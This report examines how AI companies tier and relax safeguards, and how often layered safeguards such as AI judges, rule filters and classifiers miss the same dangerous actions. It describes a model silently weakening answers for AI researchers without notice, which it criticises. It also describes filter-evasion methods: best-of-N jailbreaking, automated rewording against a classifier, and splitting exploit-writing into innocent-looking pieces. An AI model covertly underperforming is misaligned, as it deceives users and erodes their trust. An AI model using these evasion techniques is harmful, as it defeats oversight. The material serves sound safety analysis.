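Some activities remain off limits at every level, including mass destruction of data, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Anthropic also forbids any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approval changes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so the biology filter still applies to an approved penetration tester. Approved users may also get false positives on work their level allows.

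Individuals prove their identity with a photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Red Team Access requires more evidence. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation, for example, needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Companies need separate approval to use their access on behalf of clients.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme follows much the same principle. OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". The programme's first participants ranged from open-source security teams to large companies. Like Anthropic, OpenAI keeps some restrictions even for approved users.

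### Does vetting make looser filters safe?

Stolen accounts can undo much of the benefit of vetting. Suppose 10,000 people apply for looser limits, ten of them intend harm, and vetting rejects nine of those ten. If attackers then take over one in 1,000 approved accounts during the year, that adds about ten malicious users to the one who passed vetting. Halving the number of thefts would remove about five malicious users, while halving the number of malicious applicants who pass vetting would remove an average of 0.5.

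Vetting still helps in this example, because without it the thieves could open their own accounts. Anthropic seems to have designed the programme with theft in mind. All three levels require a second proof of identity at login. Organisations must also replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach Claude, at least every seven days. This limits how long a thief can use a stolen key, though a few days may be enough to do serious damage. Red Team Access already requires login methods that resist phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving up their passwords. From 15 December, Defense Access will also require these methods and will no longer allow API keys.

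Anthropic's software enforces some of these rules, for example by keeping looser access off until an organisation's API keys meet the requirements. For others, such as background checks on Red Team members, applicants have to attest that they comply, and a dishonest or careless organisation could do so without complying.

Staff at approved organisations could also misuse their access. Anthropic mainly vets the organisation and the person who applies, and an administrator then decides who gets access. On its Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user, whether or not they do security work. The limits of 75 and 25 users make the higher levels safer, because an organisation can monitor a small group more closely. By default, Anthropic also stores members' data to check for misuse.

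Anthropic also considers the risk that an organisation might pass on its access or be forced to. It is more cautious with applicants whose customers are mainly military, intelligence or law-enforcement agencies. These are sensible precautions against risks that an identity check can't detect.

Such a system still produces false positives, but some of them now wrongly reject people instead of requests. When the programme had only one level, Anthropic expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". Under the October rules, independent penetration testers can't get the access their work requires unless they join or register a business. Reviews for Red Team Access were also taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. A company that has just been attacked may not be able to wait two weeks, although it can get Defense Access sooner.

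Developers can also avoid giving users direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harmful work. Anthropic's product Claude Security uses Mythos to scan a customer's code, but returns only a list of vulnerabilities with suggested fixes. A customer can't ask it to write an exploit, so a stolen account is less useful to an attacker. The list could still help someone who scans other people's code, and a fixed product can't do open-ended work such as investigating an attack. But many companies only want to find and fix their own vulnerabilities, and Claude Security gives them most of the benefit without Anthropic having to trust them nearly as much.

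## Hidden limits and data retention: relaxing secrecy and monitoring

Anthropic also relaxed its secrecy about Fable 5's limits and its monitoring of business customers. When the model launched on 9 June 2026, Anthropic had it give weaker help to people building advanced AI models, without telling them when this happened. After about two days of protest, the company agreed to tell them. Anthropic also required business customers to let it keep their conversations for 30 days so that it could look for misuse, but from September it exempted some of them. Ending the secrecy was right, even if it led to more false positives, as Anthropic said it would. The exemption is harder to judge, because Anthropic has published no estimate of how much misuse it now misses.

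### Weaker answers without notice

In its launch post, Anthropic mentioned only the filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which openly switched users to Opus 4.8. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* pointed out that a fourth area, "frontier LLM development", appeared only on page 13 of the 319-page system card. This area includes building the systems that prepare text for a new model or spread its training across many chips.

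MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would alter the prompt, push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction as it wrote, or apply a small amount of extra training, rather than have Fable 5 switch models. The user would get a normal-looking answer that was less useful than the model could have produced. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reproduces Anthropic's assurance that Claude would "still respond helpfully", but Anthropic gave no measure of how much worse the answers would be. According to Anthropic, early prototypes had made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, so making a model only slightly worse was evidently not easy.

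Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. This figure includes both correct and mistaken interventions, so it isn't a false positive rate. It also doesn't measure how heavily the limits would affect those organisations. If they sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all the interventions, the limits would have touched at least 30% of their traffic. AI developers probably use Claude much more than the average customer, so the share would be lower, but still far above 0.03%.

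### What researchers objected to

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that hidden limits "could silently damage all sorts of work", according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible After Apology* (2026). For example, a researcher might test a new training method with code from Fable 5, get poor results and wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work. Academics who measure models' abilities also couldn't tell whether a model that performed poorly had been deliberately weakened.

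The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after the launch, adds that users can't report a false positive they can't see. Anthropic had improved earlier filters partly because people complained about them. With a hidden filter, it would lose that feedback and much of the pressure to improve. It could also widen the limits later without outsiders noticing.

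The essay reports that, when asked, almost none of the author's friends who work on AI safety could tell whether their research would trigger the limits, and that these friends were very reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. A hidden limit can therefore do harm even if it rarely takes effect, because people whose work never triggers it may still stop trusting the answers.

Some researchers believed they had already run into the hidden limits. Futurism reported that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, said Fable 5 was filtering its work on running AI models efficiently. Because these limits gave no notice, the firm must either have inferred them from poor answers or have triggered one of the visible filters.

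Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, told his followers that Anthropic was still using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, Goldman reports. Howard thought this would advance the technology anyway and increase the imbalance of power.

Anthropic said it was concerned that other developers would build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. According to Silicon Canals, it later narrowed its description of the target to very large data-processing systems and low-level code for certain non-standard chips, and said it wanted to keep foreign adversaries from using Fable 5 to train competing models. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that critics suspected the company just didn't want to help its competitors.

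Mowshowitz considers the restriction legitimate under either motive, but calls the original approach a serious mistake. That seems the fairest verdict. A company can refuse to help its rivals, but Anthropic's paying customers could not decide whether to go elsewhere if they didn't know which answers it had weakened.

### The reversal and the case for secrecy

Late on 10 June, Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology requests do. The restriction itself stayed, as The Next Web observed. Willison (2026) welcomed the change in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category altogether.

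Willison also reproduces Anthropic's explanation that visible safeguards "can be probed", so they must be robust, which takes time. The company said hidden safeguards can be narrower, which had let it launch quickly with very few false positives. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, citing other reports, quotes a spokesperson as saying that a visible safeguard must "cast a wider net" and would wrongly flag more requests.

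The reasoning is sound but incomplete. An attacker who sees every flag can keep rewording a request until the flag disappears, so the developer needs a wider safety margin to prevent this. The LessWrong essay mentions a technique from the UK government's AI Security Institute that automates the rewording, developing new prompts based on whether the classifier flagged earlier ones. Without a visible flag, the attacker has to judge whether each answer is slightly worse than it should be.

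It is unclear how much that would hinder a well-funded rival. One commenter on the essay expected Chinese developers to work out the pattern within hours. Another replied that someone who has never seen the model's full ability in AI research may have nothing to compare the answers with. The second argument seems stronger when the weakening is subtle, although Anthropic had already warned its rivals by describing the limits in the system card.

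The essay also asks why Anthropic didn't use the same method for cybersecurity, where misuse seems more dangerous. One good reason not to is that a false positive could itself do harm. If the model deliberately searched badly for flaws, a hospital's security team might wrongly conclude that its software was safe.

### Did visibility increase false positives?

No published data show whether it did. On 11 June, Anthropic replaced the system card's description of the hidden limits. The new description says the classifiers "narrowly target" frontier development and should not affect the vast majority of AI research, but it gives no new estimate of affected traffic. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 in September, it reported fewer false positives in biology and cybersecurity but gave no figure for AI development.

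The most specific evidence is an anecdote from a commenter on the LessWrong essay, who was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. This looks like a false positive, but one case can't show whether such errors became more common. The commenter found the answer good enough that they noticed the switch only because of the notice.

Counting complaints wouldn't settle the question either. Users could see errors after the change, so complaints would rise even if the number of errors stayed the same. Anthropic could settle it by running the hidden and visible versions of the filter on the same sample of harmless requests. If the visible version blocked more requests, users could at least rephrase, switch models or report the mistake.

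### Why Anthropic wanted to keep conversations

Some businesses had zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts and answers. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic also stopped honouring these agreements for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and required 30 days' storage, even for customers who used the models through another company's cloud service, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* explains. Older models kept their existing terms. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

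Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company retains data because some attacks become visible only when someone looks at many requests together. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. A filter that judges each request separately treats these versions as unrelated and may miss the one that works.

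A provider could catch the crudest attacks of this kind by counting each account's blocked requests and discarding the text. Those counts wouldn't reveal an espionage or extortion campaign whose individual steps all look like ordinary programming. Stolen accounts are also hard to spot without a record of the owner's normal behavior. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes an activist with stolen API keys, financially motivated criminals and a state spy who each ran campaigns against several victims. These cases show that the threat is real, but not how many of them Anthropic would have missed without stored conversations.

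Anthropic said it would not train models on the data. By default, its staff could not read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flagged it. The system logged every access, and Anthropic deleted each conversation after 30 days unless it had been flagged or the law required Anthropic to keep it.

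### Why businesses objected

These protections didn't solve the problem for many regulated companies. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business that lets another company hold its data may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts. Rules may also restrict who can see legal advice, confidential financial information or reports on drug safety, so even a trustworthy reviewer at Anthropic might not be allowed to read them.

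Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that businesses found it hard to use Anthropic's best models with sensitive information. They could keep zero data retention by staying with an older model, but it lacked the abilities they wanted to pay for.

Trusted Intelligence's *Fable 5, why retention is the new normal* defended the policy, accepting Anthropic's reasoning and predicting that every provider of frontier models would adopt a similar rule. But competition soon created pressure against such rules. In August, OpenAI introduced a policy that The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* compares to the one Anthropic adopted weeks later.

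### What changed in September

On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it had developed with more than 100 customers. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. Willing's headline includes Mythos in the change, but according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, zero retention is available only on the Fable models. The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else.

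| | 30-day retention | Interim zero retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Not kept | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses |
| Filters on each request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated search for patterns across requests | Yes | No stored conversations to search | Yes |
| Who reviews a flagged pattern | Approved Anthropic staff | Nobody | The customer's staff |

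Under the new system, Anthropic's software will analyse a rolling window of the customer's recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen passwords. Customers can hold both the data and the encryption keys. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic charges nothing, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage.

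Anthropic exaggerates when it says the system gives customers "complete privacy", the same as zero retention. With zero retention there is no stored conversation for a thief to steal or a court to demand, whereas the new system requires one and lets Anthropic's software read it. The system mainly offers control over where the data is and which people see it, which seems to have been the main concern for many regulated companies. Munish Kumar Sharma, the head of information security at Wells Fargo, said his bank had helped shape the safeguards "because our industry needs them".

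### What the interim exemption gives up

The filters still check each request from exempt customers, so an obvious request for a weapon or an exploit should still fail. Anthropic mostly loses the ability to connect requests over days or weeks. That ability matters because the testers on Fable 5.1 split exploit-writing into pieces that each looked too innocent for the filter to block.

Conversations that nobody stored are permanently lost, so the new system won't be able to search them. Exempt companies may have their own logs and can look for misuse themselves, but they can't compare their traffic with other customers' as Anthropic can.

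Anthropic has not published an estimate of how much misuse the exemptions keep it from detecting. A rough estimate would need the exempt customers' share of misuse and the share of all misuse that shows up only in stored conversations. If, to use invented figures, these customers account for 20% of misuse campaigns and a quarter of all campaigns are visible only across requests, Anthropic would miss 5% of the campaigns it could otherwise have caught. It had kept Fable 5 conversations since June, so it could have measured the second figure before granting any exemptions.

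The true loss may well be small. Banks and hospitals are unlikely to use Claude to attack anyone, Anthropic decides who is eligible, and the exemption covers only a company's internal applications unless Anthropic agrees otherwise with the maker of a product built on Claude. But someone who steals an exempt bank's API key gets an account that Anthropic watches less closely, without going through the eligibility check, and Anthropic says stolen business credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring.

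In late November the exemption was still in force, and Anthropic had extended it to Fable 5.2. The company still said it was introducing the new safeguards in phases. It can withdraw the exemption in response to misuse, but it is less likely to find misuse while the exemption lasts.

### Leaving the review to customers

Sending flags to the customer makes sense when an employee's account is stolen, because the customer wants to stop the thief and can quickly ask the employee whether the activity was theirs. It makes less sense when the company or its security chief is misusing Claude, because the company would receive the warning about itself. Anthropic says its staff need not review the flags, but it doesn't explain in its announcement what happens if a customer ignores a serious one.

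It also doesn't explain whether the software can compare data held by different customers. An attacker who spreads one campaign across keys stolen from five companies might look harmless in each company's records. One reason Anthropic gave for storing conversations was to connect activity across accounts, so the new system can fully replace the June rule only if it can still do that.

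## Do layered safeguards fail independently? Experiments from 1986 to 2026

When Anthropic exempted some businesses from data retention, it relied on the filters that check each request to stop most misuse without the monitoring that retained data allows. This reasoning is strongest if the layers fail independently, but experiments since 1986 suggest that they often don't. In a 2026 experiment, the number of dangerous actions that two AI judges both missed was almost five times what it would have been if they failed independently. When an AI judge was paired with a list of fixed rules, the number that both missed was close to what independence would predict.

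### How correlation changes the joint miss rate

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula for two layers that see the same requests:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of harmful requests that the first and second layers miss. Their product, p₁p₂, is the joint miss rate if the layers fail independently. The correlation between the two layers' misses is ρ (rho), which is zero if they are independent, positive if the layers tend to miss the same requests and negative if they tend to miss different ones. Multiplying ρ by the square root converts it into a share of requests.

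Even a weak correlation between the layers' misses matters if the layers are good. Two independent layers that each miss 10% jointly miss 1%, and a correlation of 0.1 raises this to 1.9%. If each layer misses only 1%, the same correlation raises the joint miss rate from 0.01% to about 0.11%, eleven times as high.

In the earlier hypothetical example, a developer loosened a filter from a 1% miss rate to 5%, with a monitor behind it that misses 10%. If the two layers fail independently, 0.5% of harmful requests get past both. If their failures have a correlation of 0.43, the figure found for the two AI judges, about 3.3% do. At ten harmful requests a day, one would get past both layers about every three days instead of every twenty.

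The correlation can also change when the developer moves the threshold. Two layers can't jointly miss more than the better one misses alone, so when the strict filter missed 1% of harmful requests, the correlation could not have been higher than about 0.3. A developer who measured the correlation before the change would have to run both layers on the same harmful requests again after it.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

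Software engineers faced this question long before chatbots existed. Some hoped to make critical systems more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority answer. This method, called N-version programming, can work very well if the programs fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases before the researchers ran it on a million random ones and compared its results with those of a trusted reference program.

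The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 of the million cases, at least two programs failed together. The paper's statistics imply that there would have been only about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. In two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

The faults that Knight and Leveson found in several programs involved both universities, so bad habits shared by students at one university would not fully explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the point where the angle is measured can be either between the other two or at one end. When asked which parts of the task had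 been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

Supporters of N-version programming blamed the students' methods. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than their critics' programs in the experiments for which the critics had published failure rates. A separate experiment led by NASA, with 20 programs from four universities, also found that the programs did not fail independently.

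Voting still helped a great deal. The average program failed on about 700 cases in a million, while groups of three that voted failed on about 40. An engineer who assumed the programs failed independently and multiplied their failure rates would have expected only about one.

### How difficulty links the failures

Two layers can fail together without copying each other or sharing a design flaw, because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for programs chosen at random from all those that programmers might write. They measured an input's difficulty as the share of those programs that would fail on it. The chance that two randomly chosen programs both fail on the same input equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. The programs therefore fail independently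 only if practically every input is equally hard.

The same arithmetic applies to two safety filters. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy to recognise, and each filter misses 5% of them. The other 10% are well disguised, and each filter misses 55% of those.

| | Easy requests | Disguised requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Missed by each filter | 5% | 55% | 10% |
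| Missed by both filters | 0.25% | 30.25% | 3.25% |

Within each group the filters fail independently, so both filters miss 0.25% of requests in one group (5% of 5%) and 30.25% in the other (55% of 55%). Over all requests, however, both miss 3.25%, more than three times the 1% a developer would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

The example assumes that both filters are more likely to fail on the same requests. If one is likely to fail on requests that the other handles well, the pair can do as well as two independent filters, or better. This is the main reason to combine different kinds of layers. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of N-version programming by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence that separately designed programs bring some gain in reliability, but no agreement on how much.

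The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again because language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to write. But programs written by the same model may well share its misunderstandings, and the same concern applies when a developer uses one language model to check another.

### AI judges and fixed rules

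Developers of AI agents often put several checks between the agent and the computer it controls. A rule layer blocks actions whose text matches a known dangerous pattern, and an AI judge reads the action and decides whether it is safe. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured whether such checks miss the same actions.

Yang used 1,119 actions, of which 560 should be blocked, 379 allowed and 180 given a warning. The rule layer had 174 text patterns. The four judges were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). Every layer gave its own verdict on every action, so Yang could count the dangerous actions that both layers in each pair missed. Yang did not give the judges the human-written descriptions of the test cases, because these often named the threat. When a judge from another company, DeepSeek, was given the descriptions, it no longer missed any dangerous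 actions in one part of the test.

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. If their misses had been independent, about six actions, or 1.1%, would have got past both. Instead, 29 did, or 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43. The rules alone missed 75 actions, or 13.4%, slightly more than Opus. But only seven actions, or 1.3%, got past both the rules and Opus, close to the roughly eight expected if their misses were independent.

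To compare pairs whose members have different miss rates, Yang calculates how many independent layers a set of layers is worth:

n_mult = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). If each of two layers misses 10%, a joint miss rate of 1% gives a value of 2, so the pair is worth two independent layers. A joint miss rate of 10% gives 1, so the second layer adds nothing. A joint miss rate of about 3.2% gives 1.5, so the pair is worth one and a half layers. If the layers have different miss rates, the lowest possible value is above 1.

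The results also depend on whether referring a dangerous action to a person counts as catching it. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. It missed 1.4% if referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't.

| Pair | Value of n_mult if referrals count as catches | If they count as misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Rules and one AI judge | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 |

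Which column is more realistic depends on whether the person catches what the judge refers to them. Counting every referral as a catch overstates how much is caught if the person approves nearly everything, as most testers did in Anthropic's study of auto mode.

Using a second judge from another company made little difference. When Yang counted referrals as misses, GPT-5.5 and the DeepSeek judge together were equivalent to only 1.26 layers. Judges from different companies are all language models that read the same text, so the same actions may be hard for all of them to assess.

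### What it would cost to drop a layer

These results show how much protection a developer would lose by removing one of two layers.

| Original layers | Dangerous actions missed (of 560) | Layer removed | Missed afterwards | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 (5.2%) | Either judge | 59 (10.5%) | 2 times |
| Rules and Opus | 7 (1.3%) | Rules | 59 (10.5%) | 8 times |
| Rules and Opus | 7 (1.3%) | Opus | 75 (13.4%) | 11 times |

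Dropping one of the two judges doubles the number of misses, while dropping the rules used alongside a single judge multiplies it by about eight. Both changes leave the developer with the same single judge, but the rules had been catching most of what that judge missed.

A developer who assumed the two judges failed independently would have thought the original system almost five times as safe as it was, and would have expected dropping one judge to increase misses more than ninefold rather than twofold. Correlated failures make a set of layers weaker, but they also mean that removing one layer does less harm. Removing the second judge can therefore be reasonable if it blocks a lot of harmless work, though twice as many misses may still be too many.

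The eightfold increase is uncertain because it is based on only seven joint misses. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about four to 20. Even at the low end, the rules would be a more useful backup than the second judge was.

Before relaxing a safeguard, a developer needs to know how often the remaining layer would miss the actions that the safeguard used to stop. In Yang's data, dropping one of the judges would let through 30 of the 501 dangerous actions it had caught (6%), because the other judge misses them. Dropping the rules would let through 52 of the 485 they had caught (11%), because Opus misses those.

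Loosening a layer may be riskier than the averages suggest. Removing a judge releases every action it used to block, including many that any other layer would catch, whereas moving its threshold releases only the borderline ones, which the remaining layers may miss more often than usual. The best test would therefore use the harmful actions that the looser setting newly allows.

Developers who drop the rules would lose much more protection than the rules' unremarkable miss rate suggests, but false alarms are a reason to consider it. In two of the test's three collections, the rules wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions, or about 7%. A programmer whose agent takes a hundred actions an hour could see several needless interruptions each hour.

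### A layer's own accuracy can mislead

Yang also added a fourth layer to each possible set of three judges, this time counting referrals as misses. As the fourth layer, the rules caught 17 to 28 of the dangerous actions that the three judges had let through. A fourth judge caught 0 to 13, although on its own it was about as accurate as the rules.

Yang added patterns for cloud services to the rules, which cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. This had no effect on the whole system, because every set of three judges had already caught all the additional actions that the new patterns stopped. Removing those patterns would raise the rules' own miss rate by a quarter, but no more dangerous actions would get past the whole system.

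Littlewood, Popov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. They showed that the benefit of combining techniques depends on how good each one is and how far their results depend on each other, so someone choosing which technique to drop needs to know both.

A developer also can't rely indefinitely on one measurement of the layers. In Yang's main test, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged four harmless ones. In a later test, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and wrongly flagged 76. The way Yang presented the actions apparently mattered as well as the model version, since an earlier test recorded as Sonnet 4.6 had produced only six false positives. In all these tests, judges tended to fail together with other judges but not with the rules, but the miss rates of individual judges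 changed a lot.

Such a change can happen without the developer's knowledge. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign was the log field that recorded which model had replied, so a developer could have been relying on a joint miss rate calculated for a different model.

### Where the rules were weaker

The rules had an advantage in much of the test because Yang, who created them, tuned them on 300 of the actions and added missing rules after seeing them fail on some of another 630. They missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of these two collections. The third collection contained 87 dangerous actions in areas the rules did not cover, such as cloud accounts and software supply chains, and the rules missed 46 of them (52.9%).

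A rule layer that misses half of all dangerous actions can still fail independently of the other layer, but it catches only about half of what the other layer misses. Removing it would then roughly double the joint miss rate instead of multiplying it by eight. A developer could therefore lose most of the benefit of a rule layer, without changing it, when customers start using an agent for new kinds of work.

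Yang also tested the layers on 558 risky pieces of code that another research team had collected. Each layer missed most of them. Pairs that combined rules with a judge performed only about midway between complete dependence and independence, though still better than pairs of judges. Much of the dependence seemed to come from cases that were hard for every layer.

The results don't cover attackers who adapt to the system. Someone who knows the rules can write a dangerous action that matches none of them and then only has to get past the judge, so the low joint miss rate in ordinary tests offers little reassurance against such attackers.

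In the main test, Yang found no correlation between misses by the rules and misses by the judges, but there may have been too few joint misses to detect one. Yang therefore also tested whether a miss by the rules changed each judge's odds of a miss by less than a factor of two in either direction. No pairing of the rules with a judge passed convincingly, and Yang states that "independence was not established". For GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with a miss by the rules making its odds of a miss anywhere from a third as high to ten times as high.

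That is a good reason to call the rules and judges complementary rather than independent. The case for keeping both is still strong because, on familiar kinds of action, the rules caught much of what the judges missed.

### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied attackers who adapt. They protected Vicuna-7B, a small chatbot model from 2023, with seven safeguards and used automated attacks to look for prompts that would get harmful answers to 100 forbidden requests.

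One safeguard was a guard model, a separate safety classifier that read both the prompt and the answer. Two filters looked for unusual text, and two probes looked for signs of harmful requests in the chatbot's internal activity. The remaining two safeguards changed how the chatbot worked. One added an instruction encouraging it to refuse, and the other gave it several slightly altered copies of the prompt and followed the majority of its responses.

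The researchers point out that people can mean three different things when they ask whether safeguards fail together:

- **The same forbidden requests succeed.** The attacker writes a different prompt for each safeguard and gets past both.
- **The same prompt succeeds.** Both safeguards see identical text and let it through, which is the situation that the correlation formula describes.
- **The complete system fails.** The attacker works on all the safeguards together, as a real attacker would have to.

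These measurements aren't interchangeable. Each of two filters might miss the prompt designed to defeat it but catch the one designed to defeat the other. The same forbidden request would then get past each filter alone, but neither prompt would get past both together.

### Correlation with no safeguards at all

Alotaibi and Ahmed first ran the same attack several times on the unprotected chatbot. The results of two runs had an average correlation of 0.62, meaning that the runs largely succeeded on the same forbidden requests. They agreed mainly because some requests were much easier to get past the chatbot than others. Safeguards could not have caused the agreement, because none were in place.

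Excluding the guard model, which blocked almost everything, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest was only 0.026 above the baseline, which is the correlation the attack produced with no safeguards in place, and the three baseline measurements differed from one another by up to 0.094. Despite these high correlations, the experiment therefore could not show that any two safeguards shared a weakness.

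Difficulty explained 71% of the association between safeguards by one method and 83% by another. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory well. The share was only 34% on Llama 2, another small model from 2023 that refuses harmful requests more readily, and Yang's estimates for AI judges ranged from 32% to 62%. Difficulty clearly matters, but developers have no standard percentage to apply to a different system.

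Several of the safeguards also did very little. When all seven faced the same 800 attack prompts, four let the chatbot's own answer through at least 770 times. Two of these four never blocked anything, so their correlation with each other was exactly 1. Removing either one would not have let any more of those prompts through. A developer could easily mistake such a layer for a backup, because it is part of the system's design and may work well on simpler attacks.

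This may explain why different kinds of safeguards seemed less useful here than in Yang's test. Differences in design can help only if both layers stop some of the attacks. In Yang's test, the rules blocked hundreds of dangerous actions, so the judge's mistakes could differ from theirs.

### Layers that interact

Safeguards can also behave differently when combined. Leaving out the guard model, the researchers counted the forbidden requests that had succeeded against all six remaining safeguards when each was tested alone. From this they predicted that 47% of requests would succeed against the combined system, but 57% did. The combination still did better than the best single safeguard, which let through 65%, but the improvement was less than half of what they had predicted.

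Adding the guard model reduced the attack's success rate to about 2%. The guard model alone let through 3% of attempts, and the experiment was too small to distinguish the two rates. So the guard model, one of seven layers, provided almost all of the protection against this attack.

The system's refusals of harmless requests were even more surprising. The researchers tested 100 harmless prompts, each written as a counterpart to a harmful one. The full system refused 83 of them, including 23 that no safeguard had refused when tested separately. A developer might have expected only 60 refusals, the number of prompts that at least one safeguard refused on its own. That number would have been 81 if the safeguards had refused prompts independently, so they tended to refuse the same ones.

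Some safeguards change the inputs to others, which probably explains the extra refusals. The added instruction made the chatbot's responses more cautious, and the majority-vote safeguard then took its vote over those responses. Layers can also influence people, as in the Tempe crash, where the operator stopped watching a car that rarely made mistakes.

A real service would refuse far fewer harmless requests than this, because most of its users' questions don't resemble harmful ones. Even without safeguards, the chatbot refused 8% of the test prompts. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, chosen to test for excessive refusal, the full system refused 398.

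### Which layers could the developer remove?

These results seem to support removing every safeguard except the guard model. Doing so would cut refusals of the harmless test prompts from 83% to 26% and raise the attack's success rate from about 2% to 3%. Few of the relaxations by AI companies offer such a favourable trade-off.

But a second kind of automated attack got past the guard model 19% of the time, with about a thirtieth as many attempts as the first. A developer who had tested only the first attack would have expected 3%, and would have been relying on that one layer for nearly all of its protection.

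The instruction that encouraged refusal also performed very differently against the two attacks. It seemed useless against the first, since 75% of attempts succeeded with it and 74% without any safeguard. It also caused the most refusals of harmless prompts, at 39%. But it reduced the second attack's success rate from 22% to 7%. Removing it because of the first test would have been a serious mistake if real attackers used methods like the second attack.

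The results for the complete system cover only the first attack, so they don't show how much the other six layers would have added to the guard model's protection against the second. The models were also small and old, and an AI grader decided which answers were harmful. When a person checked a sample of the answers on which the grader had been consistent, the two agreed 79% of the time. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about a modern chatbot, but the difference between the attacks is large enough to be a warning. A developer should test a proposed relaxation against several kinds of attack, including ones that the layer being relaxed wasn't designed to stop.

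### Failures that training methods could share

The layers discussed so far mostly check a finished model. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to methods of building a model that behaves safely. They check seven such methods, including training on human feedback and training on feedback from another AI, against seven general conditions under which the methods might fail.

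They illustrate the importance of correlation with ten methods that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the methods are independent, and 10% if they always fail together. For real methods the chance must be somewhere in between, but the range is so wide that we can learn almost nothing about safety from the number of methods alone.

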